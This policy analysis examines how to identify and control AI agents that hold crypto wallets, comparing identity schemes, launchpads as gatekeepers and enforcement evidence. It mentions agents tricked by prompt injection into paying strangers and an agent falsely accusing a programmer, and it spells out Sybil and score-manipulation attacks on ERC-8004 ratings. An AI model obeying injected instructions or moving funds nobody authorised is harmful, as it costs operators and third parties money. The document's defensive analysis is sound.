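The SEC has meanwhile proposed Regulation Crypto Assets, published on August 18, which would let some issuers sell investment contracts involving crypto without ordinary registration. It would also override some state rules and support later trading in the tokens (Alois, 2026, *Regulation Crypto Assets*). An agent project could then raise money legally under lighter requirements. On November 24, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Van Hollen asked the SEC to withdraw the proposal and a separate exemption for platforms that trade tokenized securities, arguing that both would weaken investor protections (Ishtiaque, 2026, *US Senators Warn SEC's Crypto Proposal Could Weaken Securities Laws and Oversight*).

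### What lawmakers and regulators have said about agents

These proposals mostly concern crypto in general, but lawmakers turned to agents at a House Financial Services Committee hearing on September 2, 2026. Heath Tarbert of Circle testified that AI agents need programmable payment systems that run around the clock, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026). Circle sells such a system. Committee members pressed the company on how smart contracts settle payments and what identity controls are needed when software starts a transaction.

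PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026) reports that financial officials in two distant countries raised related concerns on November 16. One is how to keep financial institutions accountable for the agents they deploy, and the other is how an institution can tell whether a customer's agent has authority to move money.

Both concerns assume that a bank or another regulated institution is involved. That is true of a product such as ChatGPT Wallet, where card companies and banks handle the payment. On a crypto launchpad, there may be no such institution between the agent and the person it pays. If the launchpad successfully argues that it neither controls the wallets nor arranges the trades, there may be no one with a duty to check an agent's authority.

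## Checking who is behind an agent

A company that agrees it should check an agent still has to decide what to check. Banks have the most practice at checking customers. Know your customer (KYC) rules require them to collect and verify details such as a customer's name, address, date of birth and identification number. If the customer is a company, the bank usually has to find out who owns or controls it. The bank also screens customers against sanctions lists and watches for payments that don't fit what it knows about them. If police later trace a fraud to an account, they can use the bank's records to find someone to question.

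Know-your-customer (KYC) checks work because the person the bank identified usually makes the payments, but an agent's operator may not learn of a payment until afterward. The agent itself is also hard to identify. It has no passport, its operator can copy it in seconds, and a new model or new instructions can change its behavior while its name stays the same. KYC records also stay with the bank, so a shop or a stranger on X who deals with the agent can't use them to find out who operates it.

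Proposals to fill this gap go by the name "know your agent" (KYA). They tend to mix four questions:

- Who is the operator?
- Which agent is acting?
- What did the operator authorize it to do?
- How has it behaved so far?

A platform can answer one of these questions and still know little about the others. When Bankr emptied Grok's wallet, it knew which account had sent the order, but nobody had authorized the payment. A scammer with a genuine passport can pass an identity check and then authorize an agent to cheat people.

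### A registry that anyone can join

Ethereum's *ERC-8004* is a proposed standard for listing agents on a blockchain, so that strangers can find and assess them without relying on a central company. The registries opened on Ethereum in January 2026 and on two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a few days later. They work as follows:

1. Anyone can register an agent. The Identity Registry issues a numbered token that represents the agent, and whoever holds the token can transfer it.
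2. The owner links the token to a file that gives the agent's name, description and contact points.
3. People or agents that have used the agent can post scores to a Reputation Registry, with proof of payment if they wish.
4. A Validation Registry is meant to let independent checkers record whether the agent did its work properly.

Nobody ever checks the operator's name. An entry proves only that whoever controls a particular wallet also controls that entry. The specification states that it can't guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work or are harmless.

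Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on the three blockchains up to May 13, 2026. They counted 173,473 registered agents. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that listed at least one service, roughly 12,000 agents in total. They found no confirmed deployment of the Validation Registry.

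The name on an entry can also mislead. A platform called Nookplot registered 6,975 agents on Base and transferred nearly all of them to other addresses, so anyone who checked only who registered them would have mistaken thousands of owners for one.

The ratings are worse, because the contract stops owners from rating their own agents but they can still rate them from new addresses. This is a Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many. Xiong and colleagues flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as likely Sybils. Without those reviewers, 87% of the rated agents on Base would have no valid ratings. *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for safer payments between unknown agents, points out that more than 98% of ratings include neither proof of payment nor a link to a task.

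A single rating can also ruin an average, because the deployed contract accepts scores far outside any normal scale. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, an attacker can move the average to a target t by posting one score of:

score = (n + 1) × t − n × m

The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9. One score of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero. Posting a rating typically cost 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains.

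The standard's designers anticipated some of these problems. They warn against averaging every rating and expect people to count only reviewers they trust, with help from services that rate the reviewers. According to Xiong and colleagues, those services don't exist yet. An earlier draft limited scores to between 0 and 100, which would have blocked the enormous negative score. It also required the agent's permission for each review, but an agent could have withheld permission from a customer who was likely to complain.

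*AgentValve* limits how much trust a group of unknown agents can receive from outsiders. If honest agents are willing to risk $100 in total on a group, an attacker who adds 1,000 fake members can still exploit only $100. This limits the damage without identifying anyone, but an honest newcomer with no connections also receives very little trust.

### Signed visits to online shops

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol relies on a gatekeeper instead of public ratings. It helps online shops tell approved shopping agents from other bots. Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, explain how it works with Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for websites:

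1. The developer registers the agent with Visa, which lists the agent's public key in a directory. The developer keeps the matching private key.
2. When the agent visits a shop, it signs its request. The signature comes with a start time, an expiry time, a number that the agent uses only once and a tag that shows whether it is browsing or paying.
3. Cloudflare looks up the key, checks the times, the number and the tag, and verifies the signature.
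4. The shop decides whether to deal with the agent.

The signature proves that the request came from someone with an approved agent's key and that nobody is replaying an old request. In Lohe and Allen's browsing example, it covers the address of the site and page and is valid for one hour. The agent can also send data showing whether its user already has an account with the shop, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*.

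Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* tells merchants that a valid signature shows the agent "comes from a trustworthy source". The signature can only show that Visa approved the source, so its value depends on how carefully Visa vets developers and how quickly it removes bad ones. The protocol also doesn't help people who receive a crypto payment from an agent or read its posts, because neither involves visiting a participating shop.

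*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reviewed public information on 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025 and found that only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Seven agents published stable technical identifiers that a website could check, while six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers. The index found no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI for 21 agents, though some of them may do so anyway. The survey covered chat assistants, browsers and business software, but not crypto launchpads, and the payment networks' schemes were a few months old when it was done.

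### Signed mandates

Neither a registry entry nor a Visa signature shows what the user wanted. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records this in signed mandates. Suppose someone wants running shoes in size 9 for no more than $120 and doesn't plan to approve the final purchase. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would go like this:

1. The agent drafts the limits, and the user approves them on a screen that ordinary code controls, not a language model. This creates signed "open" mandates, which name the agent's key and should expire as soon as the task allows.
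2. The agent finds a pair for $105, and the shop signs the exact order.
3. The agent signs two "closed" mandates for that order, one for the purchase and one for the payment. Each contains a digital fingerprint of the order, so nobody can swap in a different one.
4. The company that holds the user's card details checks the payment against the limits before releasing a payment credential. The shop checks the purchase.
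5. The shop and its payment processor return signed receipts.

If a malicious web page led the agent to try to buy a $130 pair, the purchase would fail at the fourth step. AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker and requires ordinary code to do the checking, so it works like a policy layer that several companies enforce. AP2 would also have protected Grok's wallet, because no user had signed a mandate for that transfer.

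The proof is weaker when a trusted agent provider signs the open mandate instead of the user, because the mandate is then only as reliable as the provider's account of what the user approved. AP2 forbids an agent from using one open mandate for several purchases, but a compromised agent could ignore that rule, so the company that releases the payment would have to track which mandates the agent had already used.

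A valid mandate can still lead to a bad purchase. Wagman argues that a signature can't prove that the agent understood the user's preferences, acted in the user's interest or was free of outside incentives. In her example of the botched vacation, the agent also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's own agent that quietly removes the checked bags. AP2 could catch this if the user had made checked bags a condition and the airline's software could test for it, but AP2 couldn't enforce a preference the user never mentioned. The mandates and receipts would at least show what each side had agreed to, although AP2 leaves disputes for others to handle.

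### Linking the agent to a person

MetaComp (2026), a licensed payments company in Singapore, announced a framework in April meant to answer all four questions. A registry links each agent to a verified person or institution. The agent gets defined permissions and must involve a human when it exceeds certain thresholds. Software monitors what the agent does and updates its risk rating.

Verified identity details accompany each transaction between two agents. This extends the Travel Rule, an international standard that requires financial firms to send information about the payer and recipient with a transfer. Relying on that rule may be optimistic, because MetaComp itself cites figures from June 2025 showing that 73% of jurisdictions had passed Travel Rule laws but 59% had taken no supervisory or enforcement action.

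MetaComp calls its framework the world's first of its kind, but does not say in its announcement how many agents are registered or name any other institution that has adopted it. The company also sells compliance tools for agents. The framework is best understood as a design for MetaComp's own network, where the company can refuse service to an unregistered agent.

The design draws on the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published in January 2026. The voluntary framework recommends that organizations deploying agents give each one its own identity and link it to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. It also recommends that they record whether the agent is acting independently or for a particular person, and that they prevent users from giving an agent more authority than they have themselves.

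In May, IMDA added that an agent's identity should be cryptographically verifiable and that organizations should keep a central catalog of their agents. It also said that an agent's authority should, by default, be time-limited and non-transferable. This is sensible advice for an employer, which already knows its staff and can cancel their access. A launchpad could catalog its own agents, but it doesn't know the people who operate them and can't see the agents they run elsewhere.

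Researchers have proposed ways to identify agents across organizations. Chan, Kolt and colleagues, in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), suggest giving each running instance of an AI system an ID, even for a single chat session, so that people who deal with it could look up its safety certifications or find out whom to contact if it malfunctions. They think IDs are most justified for systems that can do a lot of harm, such as those that move money or contact people. South, Marro and colleagues, in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), propose extending OAuth, which launchpads already use for delegated login on X, with credentials that identify the agent and record what its user has allowed it to do.

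| | Who is the operator? | Which agent is acting? | What may it do? | How has it behaved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank KYC | A verified customer | — | — | The bank watches the account |
| ERC-8004 | A wallet address | A registry number | — | Public ratings that are easy to fake |
| Visa | A registered developer; the shop may recognize the user | A registered key | Browse or pay | — |
| AP2 | Whoever signed the mandate, either the user or a provider | The key named in the mandate | Limits on the purchase | Receipts for individual purchases |
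| MetaComp | A verified person or institution | A registry entry | Defined permissions | Continuous monitoring |

### Matching the checks to the risk

Running every check on every agent would be expensive and intrusive. IMDA describes how Dayos, a business software company, avoided this with an agent that handles IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how much harm a mistake could do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent resolves 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets and other simple ones. An engineer approves its work on another 30%. The agent doesn't handle the riskiest 10%, such as security changes.

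A launchpad could sort its agents in a similar way. Consider one that can spend $50 a month, one that can spend $5,000 a month and one that issues a token. No law sets the requirements below, but they show how the checks could increase with the risk:

| | $50 a month | $5,000 a month | Issues a token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | A working contact address | A verified legal name, held privately | A verified legal name that buyers with a claim can obtain |
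| Agent | Its own key | Its own key and a new check if the owner changes | The same, with a link from the token's page |
| Authority | A fixed cap in the wallet | A signed mandate with approved recipients and an expiry date | The operator's approval of the launch and the total supply |
| Behavior | A basic log | Monitoring, with alerts to the operator | A public record of what the operator and agent hold and sell |

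An agent with a $50 monthly limit can lose or misuse at most $600 a year, which hardly justifies collecting someone's passport. An agent with a $5,000 monthly limit can move $60,000 a year, enough to interest a money launderer. If an agent sells a token, its spending limit doesn't cap what buyers can lose, so the stricter identity checks should apply however small the agent's own budget is.

The boundary between the first two levels is the weak point. Someone who wants to spend $5,000 a month without giving a name could launch 100 agents with $50 each. The launchpad could add up the spending of all agents that draw on the same card or wallet, but a determined operator would use several cards or wallets. The launchpad could also require a refundable deposit of, for example, $20 per agent. A hobbyist with one agent would tie up $20, while an operator with 100 agents would tie up $2,000, which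 the launchpad could keep if it discovered the scheme.

### Borrowed identities, copies and sub-agents

An operator who has passed a check can let someone else use the account. Banks have the same problem with "money mules", people who move criminals' money through accounts in their own names. ERC-8004 makes an agent's identity easier to sell because the identity is a transferable token. The contract clears the agent's payment address when the token is transferred, but the ratings stay with the agent's number, so a swindler could buy a good reputation.

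A registry could flag every change of owner and require a new check, or make identities impossible to transfer. Neither measure would stop someone from lending a password, but investigators could still question the registered owner, and people would be less willing to lend their passwords if they shared responsibility for what the borrower did.

These systems identify a key, not the software that uses it. If an operator runs two copies of an agent with the same key, both produce valid signatures. The single-use numbers in Visa's protocol don't prevent this, since each copy can generate its own. An operator can also replace a cautious model with a reckless one and keep the agent's registration and ratings. Operators could record which model and instructions an agent was using at the time of each rating, but they would need a way to prove that the record was accurate.

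The link to a person weakens further when an agent creates sub-agents. IMDA says current identity systems struggle with this, and AP2 leaves the transfer of mandates between agents outside its present version. Suppose an operator authorizes an agent to spend $500, and the agent passes the same authority to ten sub-agents. Each could stay within its limit while the group spent $5,000. To prevent this, the system has to enforce a shared budget:

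agent's own spending + total of sub-agents' limits ≤ original limit

Sub-agents can't enforce a shared spending limit themselves, because none of them tracks the others' spending. A wallet they all share can enforce it without identifying which sub-agent is paying. A cap on the wallet therefore limits losses more dependably than a detailed record of which agent created which. That record is useful after harm occurs, when someone has to work out whose agent caused it.

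### Privacy and anonymous speech

A system that can trace every agent to a person can also be used to follow that person. If an agent shows the same identifier everywhere, shops can combine their records of what it bought. On a public blockchain, connecting a name to a wallet once can expose years of payments. ERC-8004 lets reviewers revoke a rating, but revoking it doesn't delete it. MetaComp's co-president, Tin Pei Ling, warns that a long record of an agent's behavior could let others track and exploit the agent unless there are safeguards such as time limits.

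Central records are also attractive to thieves. A launchpad that collected passports could expose them through a flaw like the one in Moltbook's database.

Protecting anonymous speech is harder. Someone whose agent publicizes official corruption or mocks a powerful company may have good reason to hide from its targets. Even if a launchpad keeps the operator's name private, a government could demand it, and operators who expect that may not publish at all. In 1995 the US Supreme Court struck down an Ohio ban on anonymous campaign literature, partly because people may fear retaliation for what they write.

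One reply is that a launchpad can check a fact about an operator without learning who the operator is. A bank or another trusted issuer could verify the operator once and sign a credential containing several facts, such as name, age and country. The agent would show the launchpad only the fact it had to check, for example that the operator is an adult. The launchpad would check the issuer's signature without seeing the name. AP2 already applies this idea to mandates and requires agents to reveal only the limits relevant to a purchase. A shoe shop, for example, might see the maximum price but not the rest of the user's shopping instructions.

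Even if an agent hides its operator's name, two websites that receive the same signed credential can compare the signatures and realize that they are dealing with the same operator. The issuer can prevent this by supplying many single-use credentials. Zero-knowledge proofs, which Allen and colleagues describe as a way to prove knowledge of a secret without disclosing it, can go further by hiding the signature itself. They could also let operators show that they haven't already used their allowance of $50 agents, which would solve the splitting problem without a list of names.

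The issuer still knows who the operator is, and a court or a hacker may be able to get the name. That is a serious drawback for a dissident, but it can help a victim. The programmer whom an agent falsely accused of hiding malware, for example, needs some way to find the agent's operator. A sensible compromise is to let the issuer reveal a name only when a court orders it after hearing evidence of a specific harm. This protects people only where courts are independent, so an operator elsewhere may need an issuer in another country or no identity check.

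The case for anonymity is stronger for speech than for sales. Readers can judge an anonymous argument on its merits, and on X they can already see from the bot label that software wrote it. Buyers can't judge an anonymous agent's token the same way, because the token's value may depend on whether the issuer keeps its promises or quietly sells its own holdings. A launchpad could reasonably let an agent's operator stay anonymous while the agent only posts, and ask for the operator's name when the agent starts to take other people's money.

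## Whether launchpads are the right place for control

Spending caps, bot labels and identity checks have no effect unless a company applies them. An agent's operator is the obvious person to hold responsible, but may be anonymous, out of money or in another country. In other fields, the law has often dealt with this problem by turning to someone whose help the wrongdoer needs.

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, uses the term gatekeeper liability for liability imposed on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate, even though they aren't the main wrongdoers or beneficiaries. In one of his examples, an accountant whose client commits fraud may stop the client from selling shares by refusing to approve its false accounts, and nobody has to prove a crime first.

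The duty makes sense only if the gatekeeper can detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost and stop it, and if wrongdoers can't easily do without the gatekeeper. Accountants meet these conditions fairly well because they read the books and the law requires an audit for many share sales. If companies could sell the same shares without an audit, dishonest companies would skip it, leaving honest companies to pay for audits that caught no one.

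### Six possible gatekeepers

The table shows how these conditions apply to the companies around an agent, whether each company has a reason to act, and how its mistakes could harm lawful users.

| | What it sees | What it can stop | How to bypass it | Incentive to act | Harm to lawful users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launchpad | Instructions, posts and payments of the agents it hosts | The agent, and often its wallet | Install an open-source agent | Mixed, since it often earns from trading | One bad decision can halt thousands of agents |
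| Wallet provider | Payments, but rarely posts | Any payment that needs its signature | Create a wallet with a self-held key | Its reputation for security | People lose access to their money |
| Model provider | Text that goes to and from the model | The model's replies | Switch to another model | Its reputation, though it earns from use | The operator's other software may stop too |
| Social platform | Posts and account activity | Posts, accounts and whole apps | Open a new account or move elsewhere | Dislikes spam, but may compete with agents | Lawful speech disappears |
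| Stablecoin issuer | Transfers of its own token | Further transfers from an address | Swap into another token | Legal duty to enforce sanctions | Frozen savings |
| Exchange | Identified customers' deposits and trades | Conversion into ordinary money | Sell to a person or a laundering network | Legal duty to check customers | Frozen accounts |

No company meets every condition. A wallet provider that holds a key required for transactions is well placed to stop a theft, but it usually doesn't know what the agent is posting. X can take down a false post but can't return the money of someone who believed it.

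Model providers are weaker gatekeepers than their access to the text might suggest. They could notice a prompt injection as it arrives, but they would struggle to tell a post promoting a worthless token from one promoting a good token. Operators can also switch models by changing a setting.

Stablecoin issuers and exchanges usually act after the harm is done, but they can sometimes freeze the proceeds, which a launchpad can't do once the money has left its wallets. In January 2026 Tether froze $182 million of its USDT stablecoin in wallets linked to Venezuela's state oil company. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) describes this kind of power as highly responsive but dependent on the issuer's discretion.

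### What launchpads can do that others can't

A launchpad chooses the settings an agent starts with. Its customers can't build an agent themselves, and many won't know what a recipient allowlist is, let alone that theirs is off. If the launchpad turns on a $500 cap, every new operator has one without having to understand why.

Launchpads that host agents can also connect what an agent posts with what its wallet does. Suppose an agent announces at noon that a major exchange will list its token, and five minutes later its wallet sells $20,000 worth. X sees an enthusiastic post, and the wallet provider sees an ordinary sale. The launchpad can see both and could automatically hold any large sale that follows a promotional post until a person reviews it.

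A launchpad can also act on many agents at once. When someone finds a flaw like the shared memory in ElizaOS, a hosted service can pause every affected agent and update them all the same day. People who run their own agents have to hear about the flaw and install the fix themselves. Lobstar Wilde's creator was running an old release of OpenClaw when his agent gave its tokens away.

Bankr and Virtuals both run servers, change their software and decide which features to offer, so each has at least some power to intervene. Crypto projects sometimes say that nobody controls their systems, so nobody can pause them, but Allen and colleagues observe that many such projects are "decentralized in name only".

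These advantages shrink when the agent runs elsewhere. An OpenClaw agent with Bankr's plug-in may post through its own connection to X. Bankr then sees the agent's payments but not its instructions or posts, which puts Bankr in much the same position as a wallet provider.

### How little self-hosting costs

An operator who leaves a launchpad for an open-source agent doesn't have to use a worse model, because OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their best public models. The main obstacles are the time and skill needed to set up the agent.

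If those companies refuse service too, the operator can turn to an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the trained model for others to run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures what that costs in days. He takes an open-weight model's score on a combined index of benchmarks and finds the date when a publicly available proprietary model first reached it. On December 3, 2026, the results were:

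| Model | Score | Days behind |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, the best proprietary model | 368 | — |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model | 337 | 93 |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model | 323 | 177 |

Epoch AI, a research group, uses a different index and puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Open-weight models can also be cheaper. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot, the model's developer, charges half as much for it as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5.

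Neither index measures how safely a model manages a wallet, so models with a small gap in capability could have a larger gap in resistance to prompt injection. The best open-weight models are also too large to run on an ordinary home computer, so most operators would have to rent a server or pay a company to run the model. Either option adds another intermediary, though operators would have many to choose from.

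A three-month delay hardly matters to an operator who wants to promote a worthless token, since Truth Terminal was already promoting a joke token successfully in 2024. Setting up an agent is a bigger obstacle, but it is getting easier. An OpenClaw user can now add a Bankr wallet by asking for it in chat. A launchpad's hold over its customers therefore depends on convenience, which competitors and open-source developers are working to offer without the limits.

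### Profit, concentration and rivals

A legal duty could outweigh a launchpad's interest in trading fees only if the expected penalty is larger than the fees. If a launchpad earns $3,000 in fees from a fraudulent token and has a 1% chance of paying a $100,000 penalty, the expected penalty is $1,000, so ignoring the fraud is still profitable.

Central control also gives attackers a more valuable target. Suppose a launchpad hosts 10,000 agents, each with a daily spending cap of $500. Someone who breaks into the launchpad could take up to $5 million in a day without any agent exceeding its cap. A cap on the launchpad's total daily payments would reduce this risk, but it could also block honest customers' payments on unusually busy days.

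The pause switch is itself a risk, because an intruder or a nervous employee could use it to freeze thousands of agents in the middle of trades, leaving their operators unable to sell as prices fell. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* describes a narrower design at Curve, a decentralized exchange, where an emergency group can stop certain token rewards but can't freeze deposits or withdrawals. A launchpad could similarly be allowed to stop new token launches and payments to unfamiliar addresses, while owners could still move their money to an address they had registered in advance.

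A gatekeeper can also use safety as an excuse to shut out competitors, as Eliza Labs accused X of doing. A launchpad might declare rival trading services unsafe or refuse to let customers take their agents elsewhere. Zhang and Xu point out that the same technical restriction can be used for safety or to shut out competitors, so a court can't determine its purpose from the restriction alone. It would help if the launchpad had to publish its rules, give evidence for each refusal and apply the same tests to its own products.

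Governments may like private gatekeepers because they cost the public little. *The New Gatekeepers*, a law article on companies that police other companies, says the practice gives regulators with few resources promising tools but, if badly designed, creates "an expansive area of unaccountable authority". For example, some payment companies closed the accounts of people who sold legal adult material, often without warning or any way to appeal.

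### The payment bottleneck in email spam

The best evidence on where to intervene comes from a study of email spam, an older kind of automated promotion. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis et al., 2011) traced the businesses behind spam to find out which supplier's loss would hurt them most. Over three months in 2010, the researchers collected almost a billion web addresses from spam. They followed the links to shops selling medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software, and placed more than 100 orders.

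The shops needed a domain name, a server and a bank to collect card payments. Suppliers at each stage were fairly concentrated, and one Russian registrar had sold almost 40% of the domain names. But a new name could cost less than $1, and thousands of companies rented out servers.

Just three banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods, weighted by how much spam advertised each shop. Opening a new account took days or weeks, and payment companies often kept part of a shop's income in reserve against refunds. When the researchers placed more orders over the next four months, many sellers had changed banks, but only one bank was new to the study. Domain registration was concentrated too, but the banks stood out because they were also slow and expensive to replace.

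Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American banks refuse card payments to the few banks that served spammers. With a handful of test purchases, investigators could identify those banks faster than the sellers could open new accounts.

Card networks and brand owners soon tried something close to this, and McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, measured the results. Brand owners bought counterfeit goods, traced the merchant account that received the money and complained to the card network. The account usually disappeared within 30 days. The researchers then checked what happened the next time they tried to buy from the same seller:

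| Next attempt to buy | After a complaint (48 accounts) | No complaint (185 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Payment went through the same bank | 10% | 36% |
| Payment went through a different bank | 69% | 45% |
| No purchase succeeded | 21% | 18% |

Most sellers changed banks and carried on, but they lost sales in the meantime and probably forfeited the reserves at their old bank, which often exceeded $1 million. Sellers of pirated software suffered most. Researchers could no longer buy from the seller in 6 of 16 cases after a complaint, compared with 8 of 44 without one. Those numbers are small, but messages among the sellers support them. One seller wrote that all the programs selling software had closed. McCoy and colleagues attribute this success to persistence, since the campaign covered every software seller and pursued each new account.

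Sellers also learned to evade detection. About 90% of pharmacy payments carried the correct category code at the start of the study, but by the end about 70% carried a false one, such as cosmetics or groceries. Some pharmacies demanded identity documents to keep out undercover buyers, which also drove away real customers. One of their promoters complained that only about 10% of his orders were going through.

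### Whether crypto has the same bottleneck

Crypto looks concentrated in a similar way. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that USDT and USDC make up over 80% of the stablecoin market, so the two companies that issue them can freeze most of it. Stablecoins accounted for 84% of illicit crypto volume in 2025, according to figures from the analysis company Chainalysis, reported by crypto.news. But the 84% figure also suggests that the threat of a freeze doesn't deter many criminals.

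A freeze can arrive too late. A stablecoin issuer freezes an address by sending a transaction, and the target can pay to have a transfer processed first. Wu and colleagues studied freezes on Ethereum from November 2017 to August 2025, covering more than $1.5 billion. At least 7.3% of the USDT addresses and 18.7% of the USDC addresses were empty by the time the freeze took effect, though some owners may have moved their money before the issuer tried to freeze it. The researchers' model predicts that mostly specialists will try to outrun freezes, because doing so has fixed costs. The operator of a small token scam should therefore be easier to freeze than a well-funded criminal group.

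Agent tokens create a more basic problem because buyers often pay with VIRTUAL, SOL or ETH, which neither Circle nor Tether can freeze. Someone who loses a crypto wallet to a suspension can also create a new one in seconds, for free, whereas a spammer who lost a bank account lost the reserves in it and waited weeks for another.

Exchanges are a better match for the banks in the spam study, because most people eventually want ordinary money. They identify their customers and can hold a deposit before anyone withdraws it. But a Chainalysis report that Asia Times reproduces found a steady decline in the use of centralized exchanges to launder money from scams that groom victims over time, possibly because exchanges can freeze funds. Chinese-language laundering networks have taken some of that business. They processed $16.1 billion in 2025, out of more than $82 billion laundered through crypto,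 according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026).

The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, raised a related concern in a 2026 report on stablecoins. According to Transparency International U.S. (2026), the report highlighted misuse through transfers between individuals and through unhosted wallets, whose owners hold their own keys. *StableAML* (2026) adds that freezes lead offenders to pass money through more wallets and services. Each extra step takes time and adds fees, which may be worthwhile for $10 million but not for the few hundred dollars a failed agent token earns.

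The payment lesson from spam therefore applies only in part. It applies best when someone wants to convert large sums into dollars, and worst when people trade agent tokens, which they can do without using banks or stablecoins at all.

Crypto's role has also changed since that research. Some of the sellers McCoy and colleagues studied tried Bitcoin after losing their card accounts, but it didn't save their businesses. A few years later, PayPal closed the accounts of vDOS, which rented out attacks that flood websites with traffic. Krebs on Security (2017) reports that the service's PayPal income fell by $12,458 a month and its Bitcoin income rose by $6,360, about half as much. *Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, 2017) found that customers who had used regulated payments were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin. People who buy agent tokens already have a crypto wallet, so they won't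 be deterred by the inconvenience of switching to crypto, which used to protect the public.

### Where users go when a service closes

Like launchpads, booters such as vDOS let people without technical skills do things that used to require them. Booters are illegal in most countries and launchpads aren't, but the police campaign against booters provides a rare measurement of how many users move elsewhere.

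In December 2022 police seized 49 booter domains, about half the market. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing the Aftermath* that over half of the seized sites returned under new names, typically within a day. Their traffic was 80–90% lower than before, so the campaign was a success if judged by those sites alone.

The first seizures did much less to reduce harm. Attacks worldwide fell by 20–40%, but for about six weeks at most. When police seized 13 more domains the following May, the number of attacks barely changed. Tracking only the sites that returned would have missed the attacks that came from their competitors. A regulator that shut down one launchpad could make the same mistake by counting only the agents that disappeared from it.

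Communities can move even faster than customers. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) reports that after an internet provider blocked the harassment forum Kiwi Farms in August 2022, the forum's users gathered on the messaging service Telegram, then returned once the forum was available again. An agent's followers could also move if its operator announced a new account.

Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that obscures where crypto came from, shows that people sometimes leave a service even when nobody can switch it off. The US government sanctioned it in August 2022. The contracts kept working, but *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025) found that their Ethereum pools lost more than two-thirds of their value within 18 months. Balances kept falling even after the government lifted the sanctions in March 2025. Fear of legal trouble apparently drove users away, though the data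 doesn't show how many found another way to hide their money.

### Estimating the harm prevented

A rough formula helps to compare these effects:

harm prevented = c × d × (1 − m)

A rule prevents c × d × (1 − m) of all harm, where c is the share of agents it covers, d is the share of their harm it catches, and m is the share of the caught harm that moves elsewhere. Suppose a rule for launchpads covers 40% of agents and catches 50% of the harm they do, but half of the caught harm reappears on self-hosted agents or other services. The rule then prevents 0.4 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.5), or 10%, of all harm.

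All of these numbers are illustrative. The next table changes one of them at a time and leaves the other two as they were:

| Number changed | Range tried | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Share of agents covered | 20% to 60% | 5% to 15% |
| Share of harm caught | 30% to 70% | 6% to 14% |
| Share that moves elsewhere | 90% to 10% | 2% to 18% |

The share that moves elsewhere matters most because it is the most uncertain of the three numbers. The booter evidence could support a low figure for the first weeks and one close to 100% after two months. If all three were equally certain, coverage would matter slightly more, since improving it by ten percentage points prevents an extra 2.5% of harm, compared with 2% for either of the others.

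The formula treats every agent as equally dangerous. If a few agents cause most of the harm and their operators avoid launchpads, a rule that covers 40% of agents might cover only 5% of the harm.

It also hides a difference between kinds of harm. An operator whose agent might fall for a prompt injection wants protection and has little reason to leave a launchpad that provides it. An operator who is cheating people has every reason to leave. Suppose a rule still covers 40% of agents in both groups:

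| Kind of harm | Share caught | Share that moves | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thefts and mistakes that hurt the operator | 80% | 5% | 30% |
| Scams that the operator intends | 30% | 80% | 2% |

On these invented figures, the same rule works about 13 times as well against accidents as against fraud. The pyramid scheme Marino and Juels describe falls between the two, because its operator asks the agent for profit but not for a scam. That operator might stay on a launchpad and benefit from its limits, or leave because the limits reduce the profit.

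Launchpad duties are therefore easier to justify as a way to provide default caps, updates and recipient checks than as a way to stop determined swindlers. They could still stop careless swindlers and people who would cheat only if it were easy.

### Sharing duties across companies

The alternative to making launchpads responsible for everything is to attach each duty to whichever company does the relevant job. The company that signs payments would enforce spending limits, for example, whether or not it also hosts the agent. This matters most for operators who leave the launchpad but keep some of the other services:

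| Situation | Duties on launchpads alone | Shared duties |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger tricks a hosted agent into paying | The launchpad's default cap limits the loss | The wallet provider also enforces the cap if the launchpad's software fails |
| A stranger tricks a self-hosted agent | No protection | The cap still applies if a company helps sign the payment |
| A self-hosted agent promotes a fraudulent token | No protection | X can remove the posts or the account |
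| A thief tries to cash out | The launchpad can report the theft | An exchange or stablecoin issuer may be able to freeze the money |

Several weak controls can prevent more harm together than any one of them does alone. Suppose launchpads prevent 10% of harm, wallet providers 15% and exchanges 20%. If these effects are independent, 90% × 85% × 80%, or about 61%, of the harm gets past all three, so together they prevent 39%. If they all catch the same careless operators, the total could be as low as 20%. For fraud, the total is probably closer to the lower figure, because someone who knows how to avoid a launchpad's checks is more likely to know how to avoid an exchange's.

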